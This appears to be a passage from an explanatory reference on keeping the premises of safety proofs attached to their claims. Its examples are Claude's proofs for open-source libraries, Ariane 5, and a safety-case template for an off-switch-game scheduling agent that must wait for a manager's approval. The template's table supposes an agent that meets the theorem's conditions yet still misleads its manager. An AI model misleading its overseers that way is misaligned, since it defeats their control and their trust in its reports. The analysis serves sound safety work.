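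News reports kept different amounts of this. The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, continues "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries", wording that Keles wants to abolish, but the summary below it returns to "security properties in the compiled code". The Portuguese headline of Rockweew (2026), *Claude da Anthropic gera 180 milhões de linhas de prova*, includes a promise to "guarantee secure code automatically" and contains no condition. Both headlines lead with the number of lines, which does not show what the proofs cover. Keles mistakenly gives that number as a billion, but the error does not affect how safe the libraries are.

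OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists risks that the proofs don't cover: multithreading, code that a program loads while running, and abnormal hardware. It also describes a related result that shows how to report a tested premise. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows the written semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. A mistake in those semantics would have undermined the proof, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the 850 or so differences were known edge cases. Giving this percentage with the proof lets readers see how well the semantics matched CPython in testing, which "proved to behave like Python" would hide.

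### Keeping premises attached to results

A premise can also get lost when engineers reuse a component. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It used guidance software from Ariane 4, whose engineers had worked out that a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed would always fit in the space reserved for it, so they left out a safeguard. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and the number overflowed. The board of inquiry found no reference in the code to this reasoning, and concluded that the mass of documents had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

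Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that the engineers should have written the limit into the program as a condition of using it. The engineer Ken Garlington doubted that this would have saved the rocket, since nobody had tested the software with Ariane 5's flight path. The software did detect the overflow, but it responded by shutting down the guidance unit, and the backup had just shut down for the same reason. The engineers needed to record the premise and to plan better for what the rocket should do if the premise was false.

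In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao proposes automating this record-keeping for AI systems. Each safety claim becomes a small data file with six fields: the property, a description in words, the metric, the value, the evidence, and the context in which the claim is valid. The evidence field includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model or data set, so nobody can attach the claim to another version without being noticed. When developers combine components, rules calculate the new claims. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with 95% accuracy. When somebody adds 2,000 documents with 80% accuracy, the software computes a new figure of 92%. After release, a monitor finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers because the rate is above the 3% limit, and restores the previous version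 because it is also above 4%.

This would be a useful way to carry premises, which fit naturally in the context field. But none of the five claims in the worked example has a context field, and Zhao gives no rule for what happens to the contexts when two claims merge. Some of the rules are also unsafe. One rule, which Zhao calls conservative, gives a group of voting models the score of its weakest member. Suppose three models each classify 60% of images correctly. If all three are right on the same 40% and only one is right on each of the other images, the majority is right on only 40%. Another rule counts the chatbot as truthful if its documents are accurate and it retrieves the right ones, even though a chatbot can misreport an accurate document.

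The only evidence in the paper is the example, which Zhao presents as an illustration. It shows that the bookkeeping can be done, but not that teams who use it make fewer false claims.

For theorems, a conclusion drawn from two guarantees needs all the premises of both, except any that one guarantee establishes for the other. The company's route planner may assume that the sensors work at five metres, and a guarantee from the sensor supplier could remove that premise. If three components have five premises each and no guarantee establishes another's premises, the combined claim has 15. Even with 99% confidence in each premise, the doubts add up to 15%.

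### A statement for a safety case

No existing rule asks for everything the insurer needs, so the following template is this reference's own synthesis. It combines DO-333's demand for justification, seL4's candour about false premises and the privacy survey's question about whether the assumptions held. Nobody has tested it in a real safety case. A statement should contain:

1. The property in plain words. If a technical term has an everyday meaning, the writer explains the difference or marks the term, as Turner does by writing POWER in capitals.
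2. Each premise with its status: proved, measured (by tests or inspection), assumed, or known false.
3. The error term with its value, and whether it is a worst case or an average.
4. The setting in which somebody tested the system.
5. What happens if each premise fails.

The premises that are known to be false come first, because some readers will stop after a few lines.

Suppose the warehouse company builds an agent to Nayebi's design. The agent proposes changes to the delivery schedule, one request at a time, and a manager approves or rejects each. With the same weights as in the earlier example, the theorem limits the probability of failure to about 2.7 × (*h* + 2*m*). Here *h* is how far the agent's choice falls short of the best one, measured by its learned utility, and *m* is the worst-case error of that utility. The company wants a failure probability of at most 1%, so *m* must be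 below about 0.0018 even if *h* is zero. The company's statement might read as follows, with invented measurements.

**Property.** When handling one request, the agent waits for the manager's approval, sends only true messages and disturbs none of the listed measures, with at most a 1% chance of failure.

| Premise | Status | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The learned utility is never wrong by more than 0.0018 | Known false: a search found an error of 0.3 | The bound grows by 5.4 times the error, and at 0.3 it excludes nothing |
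| The scores for honesty and impact capture what people mean by these words | Assumed | The agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still mislead the manager |
| A true message with no side effects is always available | Measured: reviewers found one for each of 2,000 sampled requests, so it is missing for at most 0.15% (95% confidence) | The agent may have to choose between a lie and a side effect |
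| The agent weighs only the current request | Measured: engineers inspected the code | Only the theorem for many rounds applies, and its bound soon becomes vacuous |
| The agent picks the best option by its learned utility | Proved: it scores every option on a fixed list, so *h* is 0 | The bound grows by 2.7 times *h* |
| The weights leave a positive margin for each kind of failure | Proved: the margins are 1.38, 1.02 and 1 | The theorem gives no bound |

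**Error term.** The worst-case error is at least 0.3, so the bound is at least 1.6. The mean squared error is 0.0001, but the theorem doesn't apply to average error.

**Setting tested.** 50,000 past requests from one warehouse, none from anybody trying to mislead the agent.

**Use in the safety case.** The theorem is a reason for choosing this design. It does not support the 1% figure.

A developer who fills in this statement is unlikely to put the mean squared error into the formula by mistake. The table also suggests a better argument for part of the property. The company could configure the scheduling software to reject any change the manager hasn't approved, whatever the agent prefers.

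Even if the company reduced the worst-case error to 0.0018, the bound would still be per request. At 20 requests a day, a 1% limit allows one failure every five days on average.

An abstract has room for only one sentence of this. For the theorem itself, without any particular deployment, it could be:

> In one round of the off-switch game, if a true message without side effects is always available, our agent waits for approval, tells the truth and has no measured impact, except with a probability at most proportional to the sum of its planning error and the largest error in its learned utility. We do not bound the error in the learned utility for any trained network.

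It leaves out the premises about the weights and their margins, because a designer can satisfy them by choosing suitable numbers. A premise belongs in the abstract if learning of it later would make readers stop relying on the result. The premise about worst-case error clearly meets this test, and replacing "mean-squared error" with "largest error" doesn't lengthen the sentence.

### Objections to long caveats

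People often don't read long lists of conditions, and the documents for Ariane 5 show that even engineers can miss an assumption on which a rocket depends. That is a reason to keep the conditions short and next to the claim, not to leave them out. EconoTimes fitted the conditions for the 123 libraries into a one-minute story and used the right unit, 239 entry points, in its headline. Rockweew's headline shows that a careful source can't prevent a careless report, but the source has some influence. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the papers and the news stories. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. These figures suggest that the wording of a summary matters more than a chapter on limitations, though they show only a correlation, and reporters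 may treat mathematics differently from medicine.

Caveats could also bury a useful result. Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so a cautious writer may lose less attention than expected. Writers can also lead with results that need no caveat. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work on the libraries. A bug that anyone can reproduce is real whether or not the model of Linux is accurate, and Keles says he trusts a report of a bug more readily than a report of a proof. The company's engineers could likewise report that their search found an error of 0.3 in the learned utility, which depends on none of the theorem's premises and is probably the most useful line in the table.

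A harder objection is that authors cannot foresee every use of a theorem. Orseau and Armstrong couldn't have known which networks people would train with Q-learning, so they couldn't have reported whether their premises held for those networks. A theorem's author therefore has to state the premises and, if there is one, the formula for the error. Whoever cites the theorem in a safety case has to report the status of each premise for the system at hand, and do so again after every retraining.

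Even then the list may be incomplete, because authors overlook premises that seem too obvious to mention. Most of the papers on verifying neural networks didn't mention that they assumed exact arithmetic. A proof checker helps with premises inside the mathematics, since it rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption. It would have rejected the step in Nayebi's proof that needed the harmless true message. As AI makes such checking easier, authors have less excuse for omitting such premises. But a checker cannot detect that a rocket will fly a different path or that a customer's computer has a different processor. For those premises, the company needs people who try to break the system, as Fonseca and colleagues did, and it must be able to amend its statement of the guarantee when they succeed.
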